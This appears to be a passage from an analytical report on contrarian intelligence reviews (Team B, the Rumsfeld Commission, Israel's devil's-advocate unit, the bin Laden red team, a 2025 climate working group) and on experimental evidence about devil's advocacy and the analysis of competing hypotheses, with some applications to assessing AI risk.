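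Two other senators on the committee defended the panel. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report, Daniel Patrick Moynihan argues that if the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been wrong, it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. By the same logic, a panel in 1962 should have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. This answers the charge that the selection was improper, but it assumes that the organisers know which way the official judgment is wrong. The 1989 review suggests that the organisers chose badly in 1976, although the same approach would have worked in 1962.

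Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had examined procedures but declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. "The quality of an estimate depends, above all, upon its accuracy," he wrote. His objection is strong, and it applies equally to praise for the technical panels. But nobody in 1978 could check forecasts for 1984 or 1985, and when people later did, the results mostly contradicted Team B's forecasts.

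Pipes and the other members had answered some of the criticisms in advance. In the introduction to the Team B report, they state how the organisers chose them and insist they tried to assess the evidence objectively. They explain that they examined old estimates because the same flaws had persisted even when the drafters changed. They could show this only by following a subject over many years. This is a good defence of studying the record, though it would have been stronger if they had looked as hard for overestimates as for underestimates.

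The argument over the panel continues. NIPP, a US think tank, claims in its introduction to *Intelligence Report of Team B*, a set of excerpts from the panel's report, that the official assessments had become "divorced from reality". The excerpts omit the sentence about choosing members with a more sombre view but keep the next one, which begins "However" and promises objectivity. Readers of the excerpts would not learn that the panel was deliberately one-sided.

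Pulcini treats the episode as one stage in a reform that lasted from Johnson to Carter. Officials had long wanted estimates that discussed Soviet intentions and made disagreements visible, and those requests were sensible whatever one thinks of Pipes and his colleagues. But Pulcini also calls the exercise "overtly politicized" and its output biased. One result of that bias was that nobody repeated the experiment after the Senate's criticism, although the committee had wanted outside reviews to continue with more balanced panels.

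### How the estimates changed

In December 1976, days after the panel delivered its report, a newspaper article claimed that the challenge had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence rejected this claim. According to Wallop, the 1976 estimate mentioned that the Soviets thought in terms of winning wars, but still measured their forces mainly by American ideas of deterrence.

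The estimates had also begun to change before the panel met. In the 1975 edition, the agencies had already asked whether Soviet leaders were seeking some form of nuclear superiority, and Team B conceded that the agencies had become more realistic over the previous two years. Moynihan observed in 1978 that the panel's view had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy" in Washington. The panel may have contributed to that shift, but so may continued Soviet spending on weapons.

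The institutions changed more clearly. According to Pulcini, the agencies considered new ways to use "soft data", such as Soviet writings, as Team B had urged. The Carter administration abolished the advisory board, which it regarded as prone to hawkish pressure, and set up a National Intelligence Council to coordinate the estimates.

Neither side stated its main judgments as probabilities before and after the debate, so it is impossible to calculate a Brier score for either side or to tell how much the exercise changed anyone's beliefs. For example, the panel's estimate of "perhaps 500" bombers could have meant a 90% chance or a 40% chance.

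### Why the technical panels went better

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the discussions with the two technical panels "the most rewarding". Both sides made concessions, and the panels clearly contributed constructively. The discussion of Soviet objectives, however, involved little give and take on the broader issues.

This judgment is about the quality of the discussion, not about who was right, because a useful exchange between experts can still produce an inaccurate forecast. The committee's public summary does not give the technical panels' conclusions. Team B cites the accuracy panel's report to support its claim that the agencies had underestimated progress in missile accuracy, while Hewitt and his colleagues had thought that the agencies had earlier overestimated it. By the early 1980s, CIA analysts believed that the newest Soviet missiles were more accurate than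 American ones. The General Accounting Office study that Cahn cites found that US officials had overestimated the number and effectiveness of Soviet defences against bombers.

All three panels had access to the same secret data, had members chosen with the advisory board's help, and drafted separately from the agencies before meeting them, so these features cannot explain why the discussions differed. The objectives panel differed in its openly one-sided membership and in its brief, which asked for a case in one direction. It also had the hardest question. Engineers who disagree about where a missile will land can compare test data and calculations, and they know what result would prove one of them wrong, but analysts have no such test for what Soviet leaders ultimately want.

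With only three panels, nobody can separate these causes with confidence. But the committee noted that even the objectives panel made useful criticisms on some technical questions. The same people, with the same outlook and brief, did better when the question was narrower, which suggests that the type of question mattered as well as the choice of members. A narrow question was not enough on its own, however, because the panel still did badly on the number of Backfires, which had a clear answer. In that case, the panel used a technical forecast to support a conclusion about motives, and no member had the job of arguing for a lower figure.

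A panel that looks for error in one direction can also miss faults that do not fit its argument. Team B complained that the estimates portrayed Soviet military programmes as mainly a reaction to American ones. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective history, the estimators had in fact rarely recognised that Soviet programmes might partly be a response to American actions. A critic with a less sombre view of the Soviet Union would have had a reason to raise this, but the organisers had not invited one.

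## What did later contrarian reviews get right and wrong?

US agencies did not repeat the 1976 experiment, but politicians and officials have since appointed people to argue against official judgments. Five of these reviews left enough of a public record to compare. Three argued that a danger was greater than the official view, one argued that a threat was overstated, and one questioned whether Osama bin Laden was in the house where analysts thought he was.

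### The Rumsfeld Commission on missiles, 1998

In the mid-1990s, US intelligence agencies did not expect any of the smaller hostile countries to threaten the US mainland with its own long-range missile before 2010. Republicans in Congress thought the agencies were too relaxed about the threat. An outside panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, reviewed the agencies' judgment and left it largely intact, according to Thielmann in *Rumsfeld Reprise*. Congress then created another commission, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary. Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official and a critic of the commission, writes that the Republican majority named six of its nine members, although Congress normally divided such seats proportionally between the parties.

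Unlike Team B, the Rumsfeld Commission had a neutral brief. Congress asked it to assess "the nature and magnitude" of the missile threat within six months, and the Arms Control Association notes that the brief did not cover how the country should respond. The commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) says that its members disagreed about policy before and after the study but were unanimous about the threat.

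The members thought the missile threat was greater than the agencies had reported. They concluded that North Korea and Iran could "inflict major destruction on the U.S." within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. The members reasoned that new missile powers could move faster than the United States and the Soviet Union had, because they could buy foreign help and would settle for a few inaccurate, unreliable missiles.

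Six weeks later, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put its satellite into orbit, but its third stage surprised US intelligence. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat*, the host of an event with three of the commissioners says the ink "was hardly dry" when events began to prove them right.

The longer record is less kind to them. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of at least 5,500 kilometres. These dates come from Pulse Nigeria, from CSIS's *North Korea’s New ICBM* and from Holliday and Dowell (2026), in *Iran Targeted Diego Garcia Base with Ballistic Missiles*:

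| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1999 | North Korea suspends long-range missile tests |
| March 2005 | North Korea ends the suspension |
| July 2006 | Its Taepodong-2 missile explodes after 40 seconds |
| April 2009 | It launches a long-range rocket over Japan, which it describes as a satellite launch |
| July 2017 | It tests a true ICBM for the first time |
| March 2026 | Iran fires two missiles at a base about 4,000 kilometres away, and neither hits |

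North Korea first tested an ICBM 19 years after the commission reported. Excluding the years when North Korea had suspended tests, the gap was still about thirteen and a half years. The commission does better if judged by a missile's first flight, a standard it also used. The Taepodong-2 flew after only about two and a half years, again excluding the suspension, but it exploded after 40 seconds and could not have inflicted major destruction.

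Iran has still not tested an ICBM, 28 years later, but the forecast may not be wrong, because the five years start only when a country decides to build one. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian officials demand Khamenei order ICBM development* describes members of parliament still asking for that decision in 2026. International Business Times' *Iran's Revolutionary Guard Says It Lifted Its Limits on Ballistic Missile Range* (2026) reports that the Guard dropped its 2,000-kilometre limit in November 2026, but that officials gave no evidence of longer-range weapons. Landay, Pamuk and Slattery (2026) report that the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2025 that Iran could take until 2035 to develop a militarily viable ICBM.

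A forecast that counts from a secret decision is almost impossible to refute. But the Rumsfeld Commission also wrote that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" missiles to threaten US territory, so most readers would have assumed that the five years had begun. Thielmann concluded in 2003 that the commission was wrong about what these countries intended, how fast they could move, or both. The Iraqi forecast was never tested, because it depended on the United Nations lifting its controls, and the United States invaded in 2003.

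The commission was right that North Korea would keep working towards such missiles. Gabbard (2026) said in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* that the country's ICBMs "can already reach US soil". The commission was also right that governments could hide their progress. But the agencies' original view was more accurate on timing, since none of the three countries had successfully tested an ICBM by the end of 2010.

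The agencies had moved away from that view by then. In their 1999 estimate, they began to count a missile as a threat from its first flight test rather than from when it was ready for military use. This made threats appear years earlier without any new evidence. Thielmann adds that the drafters gave more prominence to what "could" happen than to what was likely. The agencies also expected North Korea to test the Taepodong-2 that year, but the test came seven years later.

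### The Pentagon's review of Iraq and al-Qaeda, 2002

Before the invasion of Iraq, staff under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, reviewed the intelligence on links between Saddam Hussein's government and al-Qaeda. Nobody outside the department chose them, and they worked for officials who were preparing the case for war. According to *Statement of Senator Carl Levin at the Senate Armed Services Committee Briefing* (Levin, 2007), Feith's staff produced an alternative analysis to "help make the case to go to war". Levin was a Democrat who opposed the war, and Feith rejected this description of the work.

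The staff argued that the relationship was closer than the agencies believed. They said the CIA had underplayed the likelihood of a connection, according to an Associated Press story reposted by Daily Kos.

The Pentagon's inspector general reported on the episode in February 2007. FAS quotes the main finding, that the office under review had "developed, produced and then disseminated alternative intelligence assessments" with conclusions "inconsistent with the consensus of the Intelligence Community". The inspector general called this inappropriate, partly because the products did not clearly show readers how far they departed from that consensus. But the activities were legal and authorised, as the *IG Report* (2007) emphasises.

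Feith's former office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, disputed the findings before publication. Its *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007) opens with a list of "key errors" in the draft. Feith told a reporter that it was "bizarre" to call the work authorised but inappropriate, according to The New York Sun's *Pre-War Intel Inappropriate but not Illegal*.

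He had a point, because useful challenges will sometimes be inconsistent with the consensus. The agencies' consensus on Iraqi weapons that same year was badly wrong. The problem was that senior officials received the challenge as if it were a finished assessment, without the agencies' answer. An adversarial review would have presented the challenge and the answer together.

The inspector general judged only conduct, but later investigations mostly settled who was right about al-Qaeda. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission, which examined the 2001 attacks, reported contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda but no evidence that these had developed into a working relationship.

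### Israel's devil's advocate unit

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose intelligence chiefs had assumed they would not. Israeli military intelligence then set up a permanent unit to argue against its own assessments, as the commission that investigated the failure had recommended. The unit is known as *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Military intelligence staffs it internally, and by 2023 the unit had shrunk to "only a handful of staff", according to The Cipher Brief.

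The unit has to question the prevailing view, whether that view is alarming or reassuring. In 2023, most senior officials believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, did not want a major war, so the unit argued that Hamas might.

The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a television report that the unit's head warned four times in three weeks that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings were letters to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. On 7 October, Hamas attacked and killed about 1,200 people.

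The warnings were right about the danger, but "a confrontation" could have meant anything from a few days of rocket fire to an invasion. Other people had more specific evidence. In March 2022, military intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for invading Israel that largely matched the later attack, according to The Jerusalem Post. A signals intelligence sergeant known publicly as "V" warned that Hamas might carry it out. An officer resisted her warnings and did not pass them to the top of military intelligence. IDA quotes a lieutenant colonel's reply that "it sounds imaginary to me."

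V had the evidence, but nobody senior had to respond. Israel had given a unit the job of disagreeing, and that unit could write to senior leaders, but nobody had to change an assessment or explain in writing why the unit was wrong.

*Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that leaders might have ignored a better warning as well. It presents politics as the neglected explanation of the attack and argues that civilian leaders' political priorities explain which warnings they challenge, discount or ignore.

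It is much harder to judge how seriously leaders should have taken the unit, because its past memos are mostly secret and outsiders cannot count its false alarms. A unit that must always disagree will raise many of them. Suppose leaders put the chance of a major attack in the next month at 2%, and the unit would warn them 80% of the time if an attack were coming. This is what they should believe after a warning:

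| How often the unit warns when no attack is coming | Chance of attack after a warning |
|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 25% |
| 20% of the time | 8% |
| 80% of the time | 2% |

In the last row, the warning carries no information, because the unit issues it just as often when nothing is going to happen. The unit was right in October 2023, on the most important occasion, but without data on its false alarms, that one case can't show which row Israel's leaders were in.

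### The bin Laden compound, 2011

In the spring of 2011, CIA analysts thought bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Shortly before the raid, a "red team" of terrorism experts took a fresh look at the evidence. Accounts differ on who convened it. The Associated Press (2011) reported that President Obama did. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who studied the decision, told WUSF (2014) that it was a CIA team whose members were "skeptical on purpose".

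The team had to answer a single factual question, and it lowered the probability. Its main reason, according to the Associated Press, was that bin Laden would not have risked having so many visitors.

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, by Friedman and Zeckhauser, reports that the estimates ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. Friedman attributes the low figure to the red team. The blog emptywheel (2011) quotes an account by the journalist Bob Woodward in which several assessments were 60% to 80%, and Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, estimated about 40%.

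Obama ordered the raid anyway, and US forces found and killed bin Laden three days after the red team's assessment, which had moved away from the correct answer. The squared error was 0.0025 for the person who had said 95%, 0.04 for anyone who had said 80%, and 0.36 for an estimate of 40%.

But this is only one event, and the sceptics may still have been reasonable. If intelligence of this quality led to the right house four times in ten, 40% was the correct estimate and the person who said 95% was lucky.

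A more lasting problem is how to use an estimate from people who were told to doubt. Suppose three analysts say 60%, 80% and 95%, which average 78%. Adding a red team's 40% as a fourth opinion cuts the average to 69%. That may be an improvement if the team believes 40%, but if 40% is the lowest figure its members can defend, the average now includes a number chosen for the sake of argument. The team's point about visitors is useful in either case, because analysts can check it and decide how much it should change their own figures.

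President Obama found the discussion confusing. He later called the decision "a 55/45 situation", according to The Washington Times, and complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". *The Point Of Probabilities*, which quotes that complaint, disputes Friedman and Zeckhauser's reading that he had settled on odds of about 50/50, and takes him to mean that he did not know. Nobody recorded his estimate before he heard from the red team, so it is impossible to tell whether the team changed his mind.

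### The US climate working group, 2025

In 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked five scientists to write a critical review of climate research. Shortly before, the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit alleged that Wright had chosen the five for their scepticism (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*).

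The government wanted to repeal the "endangerment finding", its 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. According to Lisa Friedman of the New York Times, a lawyer for the plaintiffs said internal emails showed political appointees passing instructions to the researchers. If so, the group's brief was less open than a request for a critical review would suggest.

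The group published its report in July 2025 and questioned how severe global warming would be. Of the five reviews, only this one argued that the threat was smaller than the official assessment had found.

Within weeks, Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised a response of more than 400 pages by over 85 researchers, who accused the group of selecting evidence and misrepresenting published work. In September, the US National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had become stronger since 2009. Before either reply appeared, the Environmental Protection Agency had cited the group's draft in its proposal to repeal the finding. The Energy Department disbanded the group shortly after environmental groups sued, Lisa Friedman reports, so no official body remained to answer the critics.

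The legal case was about how the department had set up the group. US law requires federal advisory committees to hold open meetings, keep public records and have a fair balance of members. The department argued that the group was exempt because it had only exchanged facts and information. Judge William Young rejected that argument on 17 September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules*, 2025). In December, the government stopped contesting the claim and the judge ordered it to hand over the group's records (Clark, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*, 2025).

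On 30 January 2026, the judge declared that the group had been subject to the law. The judge wrote that the violations were "now established as a matter of law", as quoted in Energy Central's *DOE’s climate warming FACA fiasco*. But the judge found that releasing the records had remedied the plaintiffs' lack of information, dismissed the Environmental Protection Agency from the case, and left the report in the public record.

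The government repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026. By then, the agency had stopped relying on the report and replaced it with a new analysis, according to a court motion by opponents of the repeal. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes the motion but supports the repeal and describes the five scientists as among the top people in their field. The group's report therefore helped start the policy but was not part of its final justification.

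The court did not rule on the science, and nobody can yet check the group's views on warming later this century. On the published evidence, the replies are much stronger than the report. They came from far more specialists, covered the same claims in detail, and agree with an independent review by the National Academies.

### Direction and accuracy

| Review | Direction | Did it suit the people who wanted the review? | Accuracy |
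|---|---|---|---|
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | More danger | Yes | Much too early on North Korea; no Iranian ICBM test in 28 years |
| Pentagon policy staff, 2002 | More danger | Yes | Wrong about a working relationship |
| Israel's devil's advocate unit, 2023 | More danger | No | Right, but not specific |
| Bin Laden red team, 2011 | More doubt | Unclear | Further from the truth than most estimates |
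| Climate working group, 2025 | Less danger | Yes | Rejected by most specialists; long-term claims not yet testable |

One of the four reviews with a known outcome was right. The four are not a random sample, because people remember them for the wars, laws and disasters that followed. Reviews that quietly correct or confirm a draft rarely lead to an inspector general's investigation or a lawsuit. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from under 1% to about 81%.

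This could badly distort the record. For example, 80 of 100 contrarian reviews might help and 20 might do harm. If 5% of the helpful ones and half of the harmful ones become famous, the public will hear of 4 successes and 10 failures, even though most reviews helped.

The table suggests that a review's influence depends more on what its audience wants than on its accuracy. The three reviews that suited their sponsors were all used in official estimates, briefings or proposed rules. The Israeli unit told leaders something they did not want to hear, and the leaders carried on as before. Sponsors' wishes can also push a review toward either alarm or reassurance. The Pentagon staff reached an alarming conclusion and the climate group a reassuring one, but both worked for officials with a policy to defend.

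Part of this pattern may also reflect which reviews became famous. When a review reaches the conclusion its sponsors hoped for and turns out to be right, people call it good advice and forget that anyone was biased.

The comparison between the Gates panel and the Rumsfeld Commission is less open to this objection, because the Gates panel never became famous. The two groups of outsiders examined the same threat for the same Congress within two years, but the Gates panel mostly accepted the agencies' view, while the Rumsfeld Commission unanimously rejected it. New evidence may explain some of the difference, but the members and the way Congress chose them had also changed. The commission's neutral brief did not prevent this. A sponsor who can keep appointing panels will eventually get the answer it wants, even if every member is honest. If each of three panels independently had a 30% chance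 of giving that answer, there would be a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance that at least one would give it.

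## Do devil's advocates and structured analytic techniques improve judgment in experiments?

Famous contrarian reviews are too few and too unrepresentative to show whether assigned opposition works. Experiments can test this by comparing groups that have an assigned opponent with groups that don't. In these experiments, assigned opposition has often led to better business plans, but very few of them measured whether it makes probability estimates more accurate. Researchers have measured this for a related technique that intelligence analysts use, and they found no gain.

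### Why an assigned opponent might help

A member of a group who doubts its plan may keep quiet to avoid annoying colleagues or prolonging the meeting. The others take the silence for agreement and become more confident in the plan. If the chair appoints a devil's advocate, objecting becomes part of that person's job, so they have less reason to keep quiet. The objections may also contain facts that the others had missed, or prompt them to think of problems themselves.

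Most of the experiments compare some of these three methods:

- **Consensus:** members discuss the question freely until they agree.
- **Devil's advocacy:** one side proposes a plan and the other attacks it, without having to offer an alternative.
- **Dialectical inquiry:** one team proposes a plan and lists its assumptions, a second team builds a rival plan on opposed assumptions, and the two teams debate which assumptions to keep.

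Suppose a draft report gives a low probability to an AI-assisted biological attack on the assumption that attackers lack laboratory skills. A devil's advocate would look for weaknesses in that assumption. In a dialectical inquiry, a second team would assume that attackers can learn or hire the skills and produce its own complete estimate.

### Group experiments on business decisions

In 1990, Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier experiments) of research on the two conflict methods. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), its main result was that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

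The evidence on dialectical inquiry is more mixed. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) reviews 52 studies published since 1969. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case studies and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. The experiments deserve more weight, since a case study usually has no comparison group. But managers led the process in the field studies, and the experiments left leadership out, so the two kinds of study did not test quite the same thing.

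In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry but took longer to finish their plans.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, investigated why conflict helps by comparing each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used either conflict method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not. This suggests that argument helps a group use what its members already know. However, beating the average member is a fairly easy standard to meet, because a group can do it just by adopting its best member's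 answer.

Not all the participants were students. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the three methods among fast-advancing middle managers who worked on strategic planning. The outcome measure is a bigger difficulty in applying this research to risk reports. Nobody carries out the plan in a laboratory, so someone has to rate its quality, and a plan that discusses many assumptions may earn a high rating whether or not it would have worked.

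A method can also succeed on one measure and fail on another. If a devil's advocate suggested several new ways disasters could occur, a well-calibrated panel might raise its estimates too far. The panel would have more ideas, and a rater might prefer its report, but its Brier score would be worse.

In a meta-analysis, De Dreu and Weingart found that teams with more conflict over their tasks tended to be less satisfied and to perform worse. This is a correlation, and teams may argue more because they are already failing. But it is a reason not to assume that more disagreement is always better.

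### Assigned and sincere dissenters

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. In the experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018), each participant considered a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two of the others also favored low compensation. The third either agreed or argued for high compensation.

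Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical. Afterwards, each participant listed her thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and separated her own ideas from paraphrases of what she had read.

Participants who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of reasons to support the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then tested whether the role could be made more effective. In the first experiment, nobody knew what the advocate really believed. In the second, some groups knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some did not know what the advocate believed. Sincere dissent did better than all three versions on the number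 and quality of solutions that groups produced. This was true even when the group knew that the advocate believed the assigned position.

One explanation is that people can dismiss an assigned objection as part of a game, or may feel they have done their duty by listening to it. Either reaction could make a panel overconfident. If a panel is right 90% of the time but states 95% confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.093. If it hears a devil's advocate, finds the objections weak and raises its confidence to 99%, its expected score worsens to 0.098.

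Studies of groups whose members really disagree have had similar results. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members had preferred different options before the discussion. *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) found much less bias in groups with differing views than in like-minded ones. But people working alone were also less biased than the like-minded groups, so mixed groups may have helped mainly by avoiding the bias that like-minded discussion adds. The study had only nine groups of three students.

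These results favour choosing reviewers who already doubt a draft over telling its supporters to pretend to doubt it, but they do not show that sincere critics are right. The members of Team B were sincere, but their bomber forecast was far too high. Nemeth's experiments measured how much people thought and how good their solutions were. A panel could do well on both and still give the wrong probability.

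### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies also use "structured analytic techniques", which are step-by-step methods for organising an analyst's reasoning. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised. It asks one analyst to do some of the work of an opponent:

1. List every hypothesis that might be true across the top of a table.
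2. List the evidence down the side.
3. Mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, and list future events that would confirm or contradict it.

The technique is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favourite explanation. Weak supporting evidence is easy to collect, so in the fifth step the analyst counts only the evidence against each hypothesis.

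Suppose an analyst has to decide whether a cyberattack or an equipment fault caused a power cut. The last two columns give the probability of seeing each piece of evidence under each hypothesis.

| Evidence | Attack | Fault | Probability if attack | Probability if fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three substations failed within a minute | Consistent | Inconsistent | 80% | 20% |
| An online group claimed responsibility | Consistent | Inconsistent | 60% | 30% |
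| Investigators found no malicious software | Inconsistent | Consistent | 25% | 100% |
| The equipment was overdue for replacement | Consistent | Consistent | 40% | 80% |

The attack has one mark against it and the fault has two, so the analyst should prefer the attack.

Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, gives a different answer. The analyst starts with the odds of an attack before seeing the evidence. For each item, the analyst then multiplies the odds by the probability of that item if there was an attack, divided by its probability if there was a fault. If attacks cause 5% of such power cuts, and the items are independent under each hypothesis, the odds are:

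(5 ÷ 95) × (80 ÷ 20) × (60 ÷ 30) × (25 ÷ 100) × (40 ÷ 80) = 5 ÷ 95

The four items cancel out exactly, so the probability of an attack is still 5%. The analyst who counted marks chose an explanation that is 95% likely to be wrong.

That analyst lost three kinds of information. The table had no place for the base rate. The marks did not show that the missing software was stronger evidence than the online claim. The old equipment was twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, but the analyst would have removed it in the fourth step because it was "consistent" with both.

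A more careful analyst could recover some of this by using a mark of "very inconsistent", which many versions of the technique allow and which counts double. If the analyst gave that mark to an attack that left no malicious software, the two hypotheses would tie, which is still far from 5%.

Counting only contrary evidence makes sense for universal claims, since one black swan disproves "all swans are white". Most claims about risk can't be disproved by a single observation. For example, finding no malicious software makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. Evidence for a hypothesis can also be just as informative as evidence against it.

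### Trials with intelligence analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly chose half to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it. The other half took the course after the experiment.

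The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Bayes' rule gave a 46% probability for the correct choice and 31%, 15% and 8% for the other tribes.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
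| Considered which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The technique made the analysts more thorough but not more accurate. Both groups did only slightly better than random guessing, which would have been right a quarter of the time. The power-cut example would lead one to expect the neglect of base rates.

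The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in correct choices runs from about 24 percentage points worse with ACH to 29 points better. Only 5 of the 25 analysts relied solely on contrary evidence, as their training required, and most of the others counted evidence on both sides. The trial therefore tested what happens when agencies teach ACH in half a day, and it does not show how well the technique would work if people followed it exactly.

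The same analysts gave a probability for each tribe. The four figures should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Their estimates differed from the probabilities given by Bayes' rule by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe the ACH group as "less coherent and marginally less accurate". With so few people, chance could easily have produced gaps of this size, but the results do not support the idea that the technique helps.

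Defenders of ACH can object that real analysts rarely receive exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that if the technique does not help on a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help on a messy one. Their reply is not entirely convincing, because ACH's table might be most useful to an analyst with hundreds of conflicting reports and no numbers.

Karvetski and Mandel partly met the objection with a more realistic task. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence was described in words, such as a background check in which one answer was "likely" and informants rated for reliability. Each participant first gave the probabilities these words conveyed, so the researchers could apply Bayes' rule to that person's own figures.

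One participant might take "likely" to mean 75% and expect a doubtful informant to be right 55% of the time and an excellent one 95%. If the background check and the doubtful informant point to a street artist and the excellent informant points to a gang member, the probability of a gang member is 84%. In the researchers' example of a completed ACH table, the same evidence gives 2.5 points against the gang member and 4 against the street artist. This ranks the two correctly, but the analyst can't tell from the scores whether the probability of a gang member is 55% or 95%.

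The participants who used ACH made no more coherent judgments than the others on any test. Both groups changed their minds too little in response to evidence. The ACH group also treated uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side. The experiment could not measure accuracy because the cases had no true answer.

Other trials have been equally discouraging. Karvetski and Mandel report that Whitesmith's study at King's College London found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. An earlier experiment with 24 participants, described in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no background in intelligence. Dhami and colleagues, discussing a later publication by the same team, say this was partly because the experienced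 people were less biased to begin with.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with a method that led people through Bayes' rule in steps. Neither improved accuracy, even though the Bayesian method is mathematically sound. People using either method also handled overlapping evidence badly. Those using ACH tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap obvious. People assessing AI risk could make the same mistake when several reports cite one study. Accuracy did improve when the researchers corrected and averaged people's probabilities after they had given them.

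### How little the agencies had tested

US intelligence agencies greatly expanded their use of structured techniques after misjudging Iraq's weapons programmes. A decade later, they still did not know whether the techniques worked, according to *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 report by Artner, Girven and Bruce published by the US research organisation RAND. The researchers interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 and found no agency that routinely measured how often its staff used the techniques or how the techniques affected the quality of its analysis. The agencies did grade samples of their reports, but not for accuracy.

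The few earlier studies had mixed results. In a pair of experiments published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in the first but had little effect in the second. Research on devil's advocates found that they do not always make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes increase confidence in the favoured hypothesis. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in two experiments that writing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Supporters of scenarios answer that agencies use them to prepare for several futures, not to predict one. The *International AI Safety Report* uses its four scenarios for 2030 this way, but its readers may still treat a vivid scenario as a likely one.

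Artner and colleagues also read 63 intelligence reports, 18 of which showed signs of a structured technique. These 18 generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. That breadth helps readers who need to prepare for surprises, but it is weak evidence for the techniques themselves, because the analysts had used them on open-ended questions about the future, which invite a wider range of answers anyway.

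One of the 18 reports contained a Team A/Team B exercise on a country's political future. It presented a full argument for each side and avoided the bland compromises of some jointly written reports. But readers could not tell whether the analysts really disagreed or had just taken sides for the exercise, or which view had more support. A government that received an AI assessment in this form would not know how much weight to give each argument.

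### Simpler ways to consider the other side

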